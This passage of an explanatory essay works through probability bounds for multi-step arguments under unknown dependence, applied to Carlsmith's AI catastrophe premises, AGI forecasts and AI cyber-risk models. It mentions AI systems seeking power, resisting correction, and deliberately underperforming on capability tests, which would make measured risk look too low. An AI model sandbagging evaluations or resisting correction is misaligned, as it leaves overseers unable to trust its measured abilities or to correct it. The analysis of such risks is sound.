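The smallest differences in the table are not meaningful. Unknown dependence includes independence as one possibility, so assuming it can't reduce the upper limit. Yet the upper limit is 47.5% when the dependence between sensitivity and specificity is unknown, and 47.7% when all inputs are independent. This discrepancy must come from approximations in the calculation, but it is much smaller than the five-point increase.

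### The cost of the calculation

The assumption with the widest interval required dividing each of the four inputs into 20 slices, which gave 160,000 combinations of slices. For each combination, Iskandar calculated the loss at all 16 pairings of the inputs' lowest and highest values. This finds the true extremes if the loss only rises or only falls as each input increases. Other models would need a search within each combination of slices. Every output value then required two linear programs with 160,000 unknowns each.

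The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs with only five slices each produce about 95 trillion combinations, and the analyst must find the model's minimum and maximum for each. If other inputs have exact distributions that the analyst samples at random, the analyst must repeat the whole calculation for every draw. A copula adds more computation, because with 20 inputs the probability of one combination depends on the copula's value at about a million points.

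Iskandar suggests calculating only some of the combinations, or replacing a slow model with a faster approximation. Both shortcuts reduce the work, but the bounds are then certain to contain the true answer only if the analyst accounts for the error the shortcuts introduce. The size of that error still needs further research.

Iskandar gives no procedure for choosing a copula, or for deciding when the evidence is too weak to justify one, so these choices are left to the analyst. Iskandar also describes the herd model as a demonstration that leaves out much of the complexity of real decisions. The bounds depend on unbiased evidence. If a real outbreak could cost 40 million instead of 20 million, the calculated limits might be too low even if the analyst assumed nothing about dependence.

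## How wide is the interval for a six-step AI catastrophe argument?

Carlsmith's six probabilities are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Each is conditional on the earlier premises, so by the chain rule they multiply to 5.1%. The interval below instead treats the six figures as marginal probabilities and assumes that the dependence between the premises is unknown. Carlsmith doesn't mean them this way, so the interval is an illustration and not his forecast. Comparing it with 5.1% shows how much the result depends on the conditioning.

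The lower limit is zero because the six probabilities add up to 3.85, and their sum would have to exceed 5 for the limit to be positive. The upper limit is the smallest probability, 40%, which is almost eight times the product of all six.

Carlsmith's highest figure was also about 40% when he tried high-end probabilities for the premises, but the match is a coincidence. He changed the six inputs and still multiplied them, whereas the Fréchet bounds are calculated from his original inputs without multiplying them.

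### What the two ends would look like

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. The upper limit requires perfect dependence, with the premises true in these futures:

| Futures | Premises that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | All six |
| 41 to 65 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
| 66 to 80 | 2 and 6 |
| 81 to 95 | 6 only |
| 96 to 100 | None |

(Premise 6 can be true without any disempowerment if it means that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.)

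In this arrangement, premises 3 and 5 are true in exactly the same futures. AI systems' power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity whenever the systems are hard to align, and never otherwise. Carlsmith notes that failures may continue after deployment if nobody has solved the basic technical problem of alignment, so whatever makes premise 3 true could also make premise 5 more likely.

The lower limit is zero, which is reached if premises 3 and 5 are never true together, whatever the probabilities of the other four. This is possible because the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 add up to only 80%. It could happen if people take great care when alignment is visibly hard, and lose control only when it looks easy and they relax. Carlsmith describes responses that push in this direction. After a serious failure, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on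 large-scale bans. He notes that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But he thinks such corrections could fail, especially if AI capabilities advance very quickly.

If the six percentages are read as marginal probabilities, they are consistent with a probability of this catastrophe as low as 0% or as high as 40%, though neither extreme is a plausible forecast.

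The upper limit depends only on the lowest premise probability. Raising premise 1 from 65% to 99% would increase the product from 5.1% to 7.8% but leave the upper limit at 40%. Raising premise 3 alone wouldn't change the limit either, because premise 5 is also at 40%.

The interval also depends on whether Carlsmith's figures are marginal or conditional probabilities. If each figure is conditional on the earlier premises, and each premise can be true only when all the earlier ones are, the marginal probabilities are the running products of the figures, which fall from 65% to 5.1%. The Fréchet bounds are then 0 and 5.1%, and the probability that all six premises are true equals the upper bound because the premises are nested.

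### Uncertain inputs

Now suppose each of the original six figures could be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, with the last one capped at 100%. The ranges are then 55–75%, 70–90%, 30–50%, 55–75%, 30–50% and 85–100%.

| Inputs | Independence | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.1% | 0 to 40% |
| Within ten points | 1.6% to 12.7% | 0 to 50% |

If the six steps are independent, the lowest probability that all of them happen is the product of the six low ends, and the highest is the product of the six high ends. If the dependence is unknown, the upper limit is the smallest of the high ends, 50%, and the lower limit is still zero.

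For this chain, unknown dependence widens the interval more than moderately uncertain inputs do. The uncertain inputs raise the upper bound from 5.1% to 12.7%. Keeping the inputs exact but dropping the assumption of independence raises it to 40%.

### When only some figures are conditional

A reader might trust the early conditional figures but suspect that the later ones are marginal, since it is harder to imagine five things having happened than one. If the first three figures are properly conditional, the probability that premises 1 to 3 are all true is 65% × 80% × 40% = 20.8%. Treating those three premises as a single event leaves four probabilities, 20.8%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and the interval for all the premises being true is 0 to 20.8%.

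| Figures read as conditional | Probability that these premises are all true | Interval for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Premises 1–2 | 52% | 0 to 40% |
| Premises 1–3 | 20.8% | 0 to 20.8% |
| Premises 1–4 | 13.5% | 0 to 13.5% |
| Premises 1–5 | 5.4% | 0.4% to 5.4% |
| All six | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Conditioning premise 2 properly on premise 1 doesn't narrow the interval at all, because 52% is still above the smallest remaining figure.

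The interval is narrower in the opposite case, where the first three figures are marginal and the last three are properly conditional on everything before them. Premises 1 to 3 are then all true with a probability between 0 and 40%. If they are, the other three are all true with a probability of 65% × 40% × 95% = 24.7%. The probability that all six are true is therefore between 0 and 9.9%, an interval less than half as wide as when only the first three figures are conditional. In this chain, knowing that the late figures are conditional is more useful than knowing that the early ones are, but the late ones are also the hardest to get right.

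### The same bounds for other people's figures

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for the six premises. The last column again treats them as marginals for illustration.

| Reviewer | Product | Interval if marginal |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0 to 15% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 0 to 40% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 0 to 65% |
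| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 25% to 75% |

The intervals for Thorstad and Kokotajlo don't overlap, so no assumption about dependence could reconcile them. The two must disagree about the probabilities of the premises. Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and Kokotajlo gave it 75%.

Kokotajlo's figures are the only ones in the table with a lower limit above zero, because the chances that his premises fail add up to 75%, which is less than 100%. His overall estimate of the risk was 65%, well above the 44% product. One of his objections to the argument was the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have thought his own step-by-step figures understated the risk. But he may also have been counting catastrophes that don't require all six premises.

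### A ten-step estimate

A longer chain produced a much lower figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can quickly and affordably be trained to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. This is a forecast of a technology, not of a catastrophe. They divided it into ten steps:

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
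|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
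| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten figures is 0.4%. If they were marginal probabilities, the bounds would be 0 and 16%, and the upper bound would be 40 times the product. Carlsmith's upper bound was about eight times his product. The difference comes partly from the extra steps and partly from how far each probability is below 1.

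Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that their figures were marginal probabilities. They wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied that their method was unfair, either by overlooking other routes to the same result or by using figures closer to unconditional probabilities than they should be.

To support this, they listed differences between their conditional and unconditional beliefs. In a world on the way to transformative AI, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and chips to be much cheaper. But they also expected a greater risk of disruption from regulation and war. For example, a country that feared losing its military and economic position might attack the country that was ahead.

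This is good evidence that they thought about dependence, although it doesn't prove they adjusted each figure by enough. It also shows that dependence can raise some probabilities and lower others within one chain, since success in the early steps made investment more likely but peace less likely. It also means their ten figures aren't their marginals. They gave cheap, efficient chips a substantially lower unconditional probability, so their marginal for the running-cost step may be below 16%, which would lower the upper limit too.

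The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. That progress most directly affects the first three steps. If the first two were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the product would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%, but the upper limit would remain 16%, the probability of the running-cost step. If that step were certain too, the product would be about 10% and the upper limit 46%. New evidence that makes one step more likely can therefore raise the product a lot, but it raises the upper limit only if that step was the least likely.

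### Errors that rise and fall together

The errors in a forecaster's probability estimates can depend on each other, just as the events can. Someone who underestimates how hard alignment is may also underestimate how hard it is to recover from a failure, and so set both probabilities too low.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the first step in a two-step chain has a 20% or an 80% chance, and considers both equally likely, so the best single estimate is 50%. The same is true of the second step, given that the first has happened. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the chance that both steps happen is 25%. But if the chances are either both 20% or both 80%, it is the average of 4% and 64%, which is 34%.

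Fully conditional probabilities would take this into account. If the first step happens, that is evidence that the chances are high, so the forecaster should raise the estimate for the second step from 50% to 68%. Multiplying 50% by 68% gives the correct 34%. Forecasters go wrong when they imagine the first step happening but learn nothing from it, as Silver may have done with Trump's nomination.

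With six steps and wider uncertainty, the difference is larger. Suppose each step's chance, given the earlier steps, could be anything between 10% and 90%, with every value equally likely. The average for each step is 50%. If the errors are independent, the average product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If all six chances are always equal, so that they rise and fall together, the average product is

(0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷) / (7 × 0.8) ≈ 8.5%,

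more than five times as high.

This 8.5% is the highest average that any dependence between the errors could produce. Increasing one chance adds more to the product when the others are high, so the average is greatest when high values coincide. The average also can't be below 0.7%, which is the geometric mean of the product, because an ordinary average is never below the geometric mean. The geometric mean is the same whatever the dependence, because it comes from averaging logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related.

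The range is therefore 0.7% to 8.5% if we don't know how the errors depend on each other. If six events each have a marginal probability of 50% and we don't know how they depend on each other, the probability that all six occur can be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

The effect is small when the uncertainty is small. If the first five of Carlsmith's figures moved up or down together by up to ten percentage points, with every shift equally likely, the average product would rise only from 5.1% to 5.7%. Carlsmith mentions this kind of problem in a footnote. He tried drawing the premises' probabilities at random from ranges, and found that this narrowed his results somewhat but failed to capture certain correlations.

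### Mixing the answers to a survey

One entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk relied heavily on random draws of this kind. The contestant asked 42 people from online forums for their probabilities on a modified version of Carlsmith's premises, which assumed that advanced AI would be invented and had no 2070 deadline. A computer then simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each forecast, it picked one answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together, so the figures for alignment and disempowerment could come from different people.

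The main result was a risk of about 1.6%, which matches the figure in the six-step example above only by coincidence. It came from the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The ordinary average was 9.6%. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and the contestant concluded that the real risk was more likely than not below 3% too.

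Picking each answer separately treats the errors as independent. In a commenter's example of how this can go wrong, one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 99% chance. Multiplying each person's figures gives 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks between their answers at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasts combine figures from both people in a way that neither believes.

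The contestant called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against the method, and the essay had already listed correlated answers as a weakness. But the contestant thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to change the conclusion. Most of them involved the question about alignment, and merging some of the steps had given similar results. After another commenter suggested a direct test, the contestant multiplied each person's own answers instead of mixing them:

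| Measure | Answers mixed | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |

The contestant thought that mixing the answers might understate the risk by about half, which was not serious when people's estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. This is a reasonable defense of the result's rough scale, and the comparison is inexact because some people skipped questions. But the method is not robust to correlation, since ignoring it nearly halves the average risk estimate.

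The headline measure also made the problem look smaller. Dependence between errors does not change the geometric mean of a product, and it changes the geometric mean of the odds only slightly when the probabilities are low. It affects the ordinary average much more.

The ordinary average also gives the probability of the catastrophe when someone is unsure which level of risk is correct. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, that probability is 5.05%, whereas the geometric mean is about 1%. The geometric mean of the odds is easier to justify for combining forecasts from people with similar information. It has done well in some tests of that use, but those tests do not justify mixing different people's steps.

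Keeping each person's answers together still doesn't reveal errors that all 42 people might share, such as being too worried about AI or not worried enough. Carlsmith raised a similar doubt about his own estimate, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it.

### How recent models handle dependence

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. They found that most current models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so progress in AI is likely to make several steps of an attack easier at once.

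They also explain why modelers make the assumption anyway. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45. Each correlation is another uncertain number to estimate, and the added uncertainty can cancel the benefit of including it. They therefore see a good case for models with few parameters.

Older methods have the same weakness. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) discusses FAIR, a leading framework for estimating the financial cost of cybersecurity risks. Analysts who use it often assume that the factors are independent, which can make very large losses look less likely than they are.

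A branching model can avoid the assumption if each probability is conditional on the branch it belongs to. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned (p₃), and that it resists correction (p₄). The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The formula is exact if p₄ is the probability that an aligned AI resists correction once it has taken over, and the other probabilities are conditional in the same way. With all four at 50%, it gives 18.75%. But if the four 50% figures were separately estimated marginal probabilities, the answer could be anything from 0 to 50%.

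Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine each stage of a possible catastrophe separately, from the first failure to the loss of any chance of recovery, but give no numerical estimate. They warn that separating prevention from recovery doesn't make them independent, because both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.

The most detailed recent models are of cyberattacks that use AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of attack. Both use Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which events each probability is conditional on. If several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, the modeler can add that cause to the diagram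 instead of choosing a copula.

Barrett and colleagues asked experts for the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and that the AI has a certain score on a capability test. Conditioning on the score accounts for some of the dependence between steps, because a more capable AI helps with many of them.

They argue that experts need to condition each step's probability only on the previous step, because an attack fails if any step fails. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact answer if reaching one step means that all the earlier ones succeeded. Otherwise the answer can be wrong. Suppose three steps each succeed half the time, the first and third always succeed or fail together, and the second is independent of both. All three succeed 25% of the time, but conditioning only on the previous step gives 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%. The experts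 must therefore picture an attack in which every earlier step has succeeded.

The models still treat an attacker's methods as independent when the attacker can try several and needs only one to work. Murray and colleagues also note that the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. If the two rise together, multiplying their separate averages understates the expected damage.

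The models account for errors better because each simulation takes all its figures from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the rest. This keeps the correlations that the contest entry lost by mixing answers from different people.

It cannot correct an error that affects every expert. The estimates depend on tests of what AI systems can do, and those tests may miss some abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because a system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues warn that this would make the risk look too low in all of their models. They expect that the probability of such a failure, if included, would matter more than any other parameter.

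## What knowledge about dependence narrows the interval?

The interval from 0 to 40% assumes no knowledge of how Carlsmith's six premises depend on each other. Most people who have thought about the premises know something about this dependence, even if they can't give exact conditional probabilities. For instance, they may be confident that one premise being true doesn't make the next less likely.

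The chain rule shows how much such knowledge is worth. For each step after the first, divide its probability given all the earlier steps by its marginal probability, and call the result the step's multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that the earlier steps make no difference, and a multiplier of 1.5 means that they make the step one and a half times as likely. The chain rule then becomes

P(all steps) = product of the marginal probabilities × product of the multipliers.

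If Carlsmith's six figures are marginal probabilities, their product is 5.1%. To get the probability that all six events occur, we multiply this by a factor that accounts for the dependence between them. If the dependence is unknown, that factor could be anything from 0 to about 7.8, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 40%.

Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40% given strong incentives and at 35% when he no longer took them for granted, which implies a multiplier of about 40/35, or 1.14.

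### Positive dependence

A chain has positive dependence if the success of earlier steps never makes a later step less likely. Each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded, is then at least its marginal probability, so the probability of the whole chain is at least the product of the marginal probabilities. For Carlsmith's figures, this raises the lower limit from zero to 5.1%.

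The upper limit stays at 40%, because the nested arrangement that reaches it also has positive dependence. In that arrangement, a new step happens either whenever all the earlier ones do or only when they do, and in both cases the multiplier is at least 1. Independence reaches the lower limit, so 5.1% to 40% is the best possible interval.

If a forecaster knows only that the dependence among six events is positive, the product of their marginal probabilities is the lowest possible value for the probability that all six occur. It would be a mistake to present that product as a central estimate.

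Ferson and colleagues, following a suggestion by Williamson, give limits on the probability that two events with probabilities a and b both occur. Under positive dependence, this probability is between ab and min(a, b). Under negative dependence, where one event never makes the other more likely, it is between max(0, a + b − 1) and ab.

In one of their examples, two events have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005. If the dependence is positive, the probability that both happen is between 0.000015 and 0.003, so the upper limit is still 200 times the lower one. This does little to help an engineer show that two safeguards will rarely fail together. Negative dependence would help much more, because the upper limit would then be the product, 0.000015. If every multiplier in Carlsmith's chain were at most 1, the interval would be 0 to 5.1%.

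The lower limit also holds under a weaker condition than positive dependence. The probability of the chain is at least 5.1% whenever the product of the multipliers is at least 1, so a multiplier above 1 at one step can make up for one below 1 at another.

If each step requires all the earlier ones, the dependence is certain to be positive, but the probability that all the steps hold is then exactly the last step's marginal probability. The sign of the dependence is in doubt only when a later step could hold without the earlier ones.

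### Could the steps of an AI catastrophe be negatively dependent?

The most plausible cause of negative dependence is a warning shot, a failure that alarms people enough to cause the recalls, laws or bans that Carlsmith describes.

For example, suppose premise 5 means that people would fail to contain AI power-seeking if it arose, so it can be true even if the damage in premise 4 never occurs. Its marginal probability is 40%. If more than $1 trillion of damage would lead governments and companies to act, the probability given that damage might be 30%. It would then have to be above 40% in some cases without that damage, perhaps because people who had received no warning would be less prepared.

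The multiplier for premise 5 is now 0.75. If all the other multipliers are 1, the probability of the whole chain falls from 5.1% to 3.9%. A multiplier of 1.33 for premise 3, which would raise its probability from 40% to 53%, would cancel this reduction.

But a corrective response doesn't by itself show that the multiplier is below 1. Damage on that scale would also be evidence that the systems were powerful and that existing safeguards didn't work, which should raise the estimated probability of failure at the next step. The dependence is negative only if the response lowers that probability by more than the evidence raises it.

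Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that corrections would work as well for AI as they have for other technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist the cleanup, as a power-seeking AI system might. Such a system might also be better at planning than the people trying to stop it. This argument is about how such systems would behave and isn't evidence from an actual case, but it weakens the analogy with industries that became safer after accidents.

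So positive dependence is a reasonable but uncertain assumption for this chain. A weaker assumption also raises the lower limit. If the earlier steps could reduce a later step's probability by at most a quarter, the lower limit for Carlsmith's figures would be 1.4% instead of zero.

### Why checking each pair is not enough

Checking the premises two at a time is not enough to establish positive dependence among all of them. For example, two fair coin tosses define three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins differ. Any two of these events are independent, but all three cannot occur together, so their joint probability is 0, below the minimum of 1/8 that positive dependence would require.

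| Outcome | First heads | Second heads | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heads, tails | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, tails | No | No | No |

Each of the three events has a probability of 50%, and each pair happens together in one outcome out of four, or 25%, so every pair is independent. But all three events never happen together, whereas full independence would make the probability 12.5%. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that the mathematician William Feller credited Sergei Bernstein with one of the earliest examples of this kind.

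Even if every pair of events is positively dependent, the probability that all the events happen together can still be zero. Suppose three events each happen in 40 of 100 futures. Each pair happens without the third event in 18 futures, each event happens alone in 4, and none happens in the remaining 34. Any two events then happen together 18% of the time, more than the 16% that independence would give, but all three never happen together.

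In both examples, the multiplier for the third event is zero because it never happens once the other two have. Its relationship with either one alone doesn't reveal this. To establish the 5.1% lower limit, a forecaster has to consider each premise while imagining that all the earlier ones have come true. Estimating conditional probabilities requires the same difficult exercise, but here the forecaster only has to judge whether the probability goes up or down, not by how much.

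We can learn little about alternative routes to an outcome from positive dependence in a chain. If the third event in the coin example is "the coins match" instead of "the coins differ", it is certain when both coins land heads, so the chain has positive dependence, and all three events happen 25% of the time. But at least one happens on every toss, compared with 87.5% of tosses under full independence.

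If two events are positively dependent, the probability that at least one happens is no higher than it would be under independence. For three or more events, the same guarantee requires that some of the events not happening never makes another more likely to happen.

### What one known pair can do

Facts about pairs of premises can lower the upper limit, because the probability that all six premises are true can't exceed the joint probability of any two. These facts can't establish positive dependence, however.

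The interval narrows most if we assume independence between premises 3 and 5, which have the lowest probabilities, at 40% each. The probability that both are true is then 16%, so the upper limit falls from 40% to 16%. The table shows the effect of assuming independence for each possible pair, with nothing assumed about the rest.

| Independent pair | Probability of both | Upper limit for all six |
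|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 or 5, with 1 or 4 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 or 5, with 2 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 or 5, with 6 | 38% | 38% |
| Any other pair | 42% or more | 40% |

The lower limit remains zero in every row.

Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, call this kind of exercise "pinching". An analyst pretends to know more about one uncertain input, repeats the calculation, and checks how much the result narrows. This helps show where further research would be most worthwhile. They describe pinching for uncertain quantities, but an analyst can also pinch an unknown dependence.

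They also point out that the analyst has to choose what knowledge to imagine gaining. The table covers only the case where a pair turns out to be independent. If premises 3 and 5 turned out to be perfectly dependent instead, the upper limit would stay at 40%.

Independence is probably too optimistic for this pair, since both premises may depend on how hard alignment is. But the cap works with any joint probability. A forecaster could ask how likely premise 5 is in worlds where premise 3 is true, leaving the other four premises aside. If the answer is 60%, both are true 40% × 60% = 24% of the time, and the whole chain can't exceed 24%. This requires imagining one condition instead of four. (If the forecaster has a correlation between the two events' indicators instead, each 0.1 of correlation adds 2.4 percentage points to the cap of 16%.)

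### If every pair is independent

Six premises form 15 pairs. If all 15 are independent, the formula by Ramachandra and Natarajan for the highest probability of at least one event can be applied to the steps' failures. This gives the lowest possible probability of the whole chain:

max(0, p₁ × (1 − the sum of the other steps' failure probabilities)),

where p₁ is the probability of the least likely step. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that this limit is best possible. For Carlsmith's figures it is zero, because the failure probabilities of the other five premises add up to 155%.

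If every pair of the six premises is independent, several upper limits apply to the probability that all six are true. The lowest for these figures is the product of the two smallest probabilities, 16%. Some arrangement of the premises reaches that limit, so 0 to 16% is the best possible interval. Knowing only that premises 3 and 5 are independent gives the same interval, so knowing that the other 14 pairs are independent doesn't narrow it further.

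The result is very different for a chain of reliable steps. If six steps each succeed with a probability of 90%, and nothing is known about their dependence, the whole chain's probability of success can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If every pair of steps is independent, the lower limit rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 45%. For the upper limit, the six failure probabilities add up to 60%, but this total counts joint failures more than once. Each of the 15 pairs of steps fails together 1% of the time, and subtracting these 15 percentage points removes at least the excess. The chain therefore fails at least 45% of the time and succeeds at most 55% of the time.

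Pairwise independence narrows this interval from 50 percentage points to 10, and the narrower interval contains the answer under full independence, 53%. When failures are rare, three or more seldom have to occur together, so information about pairs largely determines the answer. Carlsmith's premises are too likely to fail for pairwise information to determine the answer this closely.

For his chain, it would be more useful to know that a few of the weakest premises are fully independent of each other. If the three weakest were independent, the upper limit would be 40% × 40% × 65% = 10.4%. If the four weakest were, it would be 6.8%, only slightly above the product of all six.

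### Limiting how much earlier steps can help

People who doubt that the premises are independent may still think the dependence is moderate. They can express this by capping the multipliers. With a cap of 1.25, for example, the earlier premises can raise the probability of premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to at most 50%.

The limits below are an illustrative calculation from Carlsmith's six figures, not an established result. The calculation starts with the 65% probability of premise 1 and adds one premise at a time:

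1. Multiply the new premise's marginal probability by the cap, and use 100% if the result is higher than that.
2. Multiply the running total by this figure.
3. If the new total is higher than the new premise's marginal probability, reduce it to that probability, because the premises can't all be true more often than the newest one is.

| Premises included | Cap of 1.25 | Cap of 1.5 | Cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
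| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 1–2 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 1–3 | 32.5% | 39% | 40% |
| 1–4 | 26.4% | 38% | 40% |
| 1–5 | 13.2% | 22.8% | 32% |
| All six | 13.2% | 22.8% | 32% |

When the cap is 2, the third step gives a limit of 32%, because the first three premises can all be true at most 40% of the time and premise 5 can be true in at most 80% of those cases. Without this step, the answer would be 41.6%, and the cap would seem to add nothing to the ordinary limit of 40%. The limit returns to 40% only when the cap is 2.5 or more, which allows premise 5 to be true whenever the first three are.

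If the dependence is also positive, the lower limit is 5.1%. With a cap of 1.25, the interval is then 5.1% to 13.2%, less than a quarter as wide as the original.

Capping a single step can be enough to lower the upper limit. If the only added knowledge is that premise 5 is at most 50% likely when the first four premises are true, the upper limit is 40% × 50% = 20%. Capping only premise 3 at 50% would reduce it just to 32.5%.

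The cap is hard to justify. Carlsmith's multiplier of about 1.14 for premise 3 fits under all three caps in the table, but it accounts only for strong incentives, and later premises are conditional on more. Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination is a warning against choosing a low cap. If his figures were in effect marginal probabilities, raising the combined probability of the last two stages from 25% to about 74% requires a multiplier of about 1.7 for each, which is above a cap of 1.5.

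A multiplier may be easier to judge because it has the same value in both directions. If the first four premises being true makes the fifth 1.25 times as likely, then the fifth being true makes the first four, taken together, 1.25 times as likely. A forecaster whose estimates for the two directions are very different has found an inconsistency.

### The Reactor Safety Study's compromise

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) used fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Its analysts needed the probabilities of several parts failing together, but had little data on how the failures depended on each other.

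*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes how the study estimated the probability of several failures occurring together. The analysts used the product of the separate probabilities as a lower bound and the smallest of those probabilities as an upper bound. When they judged that the failures were only loosely connected, they used the geometric mean of the two bounds, which is the square root of their product.

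For example, an operator might forget to reopen two valves after maintenance. If each error has a probability of 1%, the bounds are 0.01% and 1%, and the estimate is 0.1%. For Carlsmith's figures, the same rule gives

√(5.1% × 40%) ≈ 14%.

The rule assumes positive dependence, although the study called the product a lower bound without qualification. With no assumption about dependence, the lower limit for the two valves would be zero, and so would the geometric mean.

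The choice of the geometric mean relied on a further assumption that the possible values followed a lognormal distribution. The logarithms of such values form a bell curve, so the median is halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The marginal probabilities don't support this choice over any other.

A review group chaired by H. W. Lewis examined the study for the commission. In its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind" and called criticism of it "entirely justified".

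The study's main example was the failure of three neighboring control rods, which are used to shut down a reactor. Each rod failed with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail with a probability of 10⁻¹², which the study used as its lower bound. For this example, it set the upper bound at 10⁻⁶ instead of using the smallest individual probability, 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻⁶ came from a model in which all three rods fail in 1% of the cases where one does. The geometric mean of the two bounds was 10⁻⁹.

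Lewis and colleagues considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the bounds on any particular scale. If the study had assumed a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one, its estimate from the same bounds would have been their arithmetic mean, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high.

The choice of scale matters less for Carlsmith's figures, because the upper bound is only eight times the lower one instead of a million times. The arithmetic mean of 5.1% and 40% is 23%, and the geometric mean is 14%. But there is no more reason to treat one of these as the probability of the catastrophe than the other, and someone who reported only "14%" would hide how much the number depends on the choice of formula.

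Samanta and Mitra add that the rule increasingly understates the risk as the separate failures become rarer, because the product of their probabilities falls much faster than the smallest probability and lowers the estimate. They also object that the study applied the rule to every kind of dependent failure, whatever the cause.

One of the two alternatives they tried was to keep the bounds, fit several common distributions between them, and treat the spread of the resulting estimates as part of the uncertainty. This makes the problem more visible, but the result still depends on which distributions the analyst includes, and they acknowledged that the lack of data made any single choice hard to defend.

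Their other model starts from independence and raises each conditional probability by an amount based on how the failures happen. An operator who makes a mistake on the first valve may repeat it on the second and third, but a later mistake doesn't affect the first valve, because an operator who handled it correctly has little reason to go back to it. The model uses this knowledge of the work, including the order of the tasks, instead of an arbitrary midpoint.

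Lewis and colleagues considered the study's fault-tree method sound and recommended using it more widely, but they were certain that the study had understated its margins of error. Where data were too scarce, they preferred bounds to a single number, and they wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty through every later stage of the calculation. They also warned that bounds are useful only if they aren't too wide.

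## How wrong can independence be when several safeguards must all fail?

Some arguments about AI catastrophe start from the safeguards against it. Harm occurs only if every safeguard fails, so the events in the chain are the safeguards' failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes this approach as defense in depth, a strategy common in nuclear and other safety-critical engineering. It uses several safeguards so that the system stays safe even if some fail.

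Suppose an AI developer has four layers of protection, and each fails 10% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four layers fail together is the product 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With no assumption about dependence, the n-event formula gives a range from 0 to 1 in 10. The upper limit is 1,000 times the product. If the dependence is positive, the probability is at least the product.

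Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in 10 billion occasions. If they are perfectly dependent, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique. Adding more techniques with the same 10% failure rate never lowers this upper limit on the probability that all of them fail.

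### One shared cause

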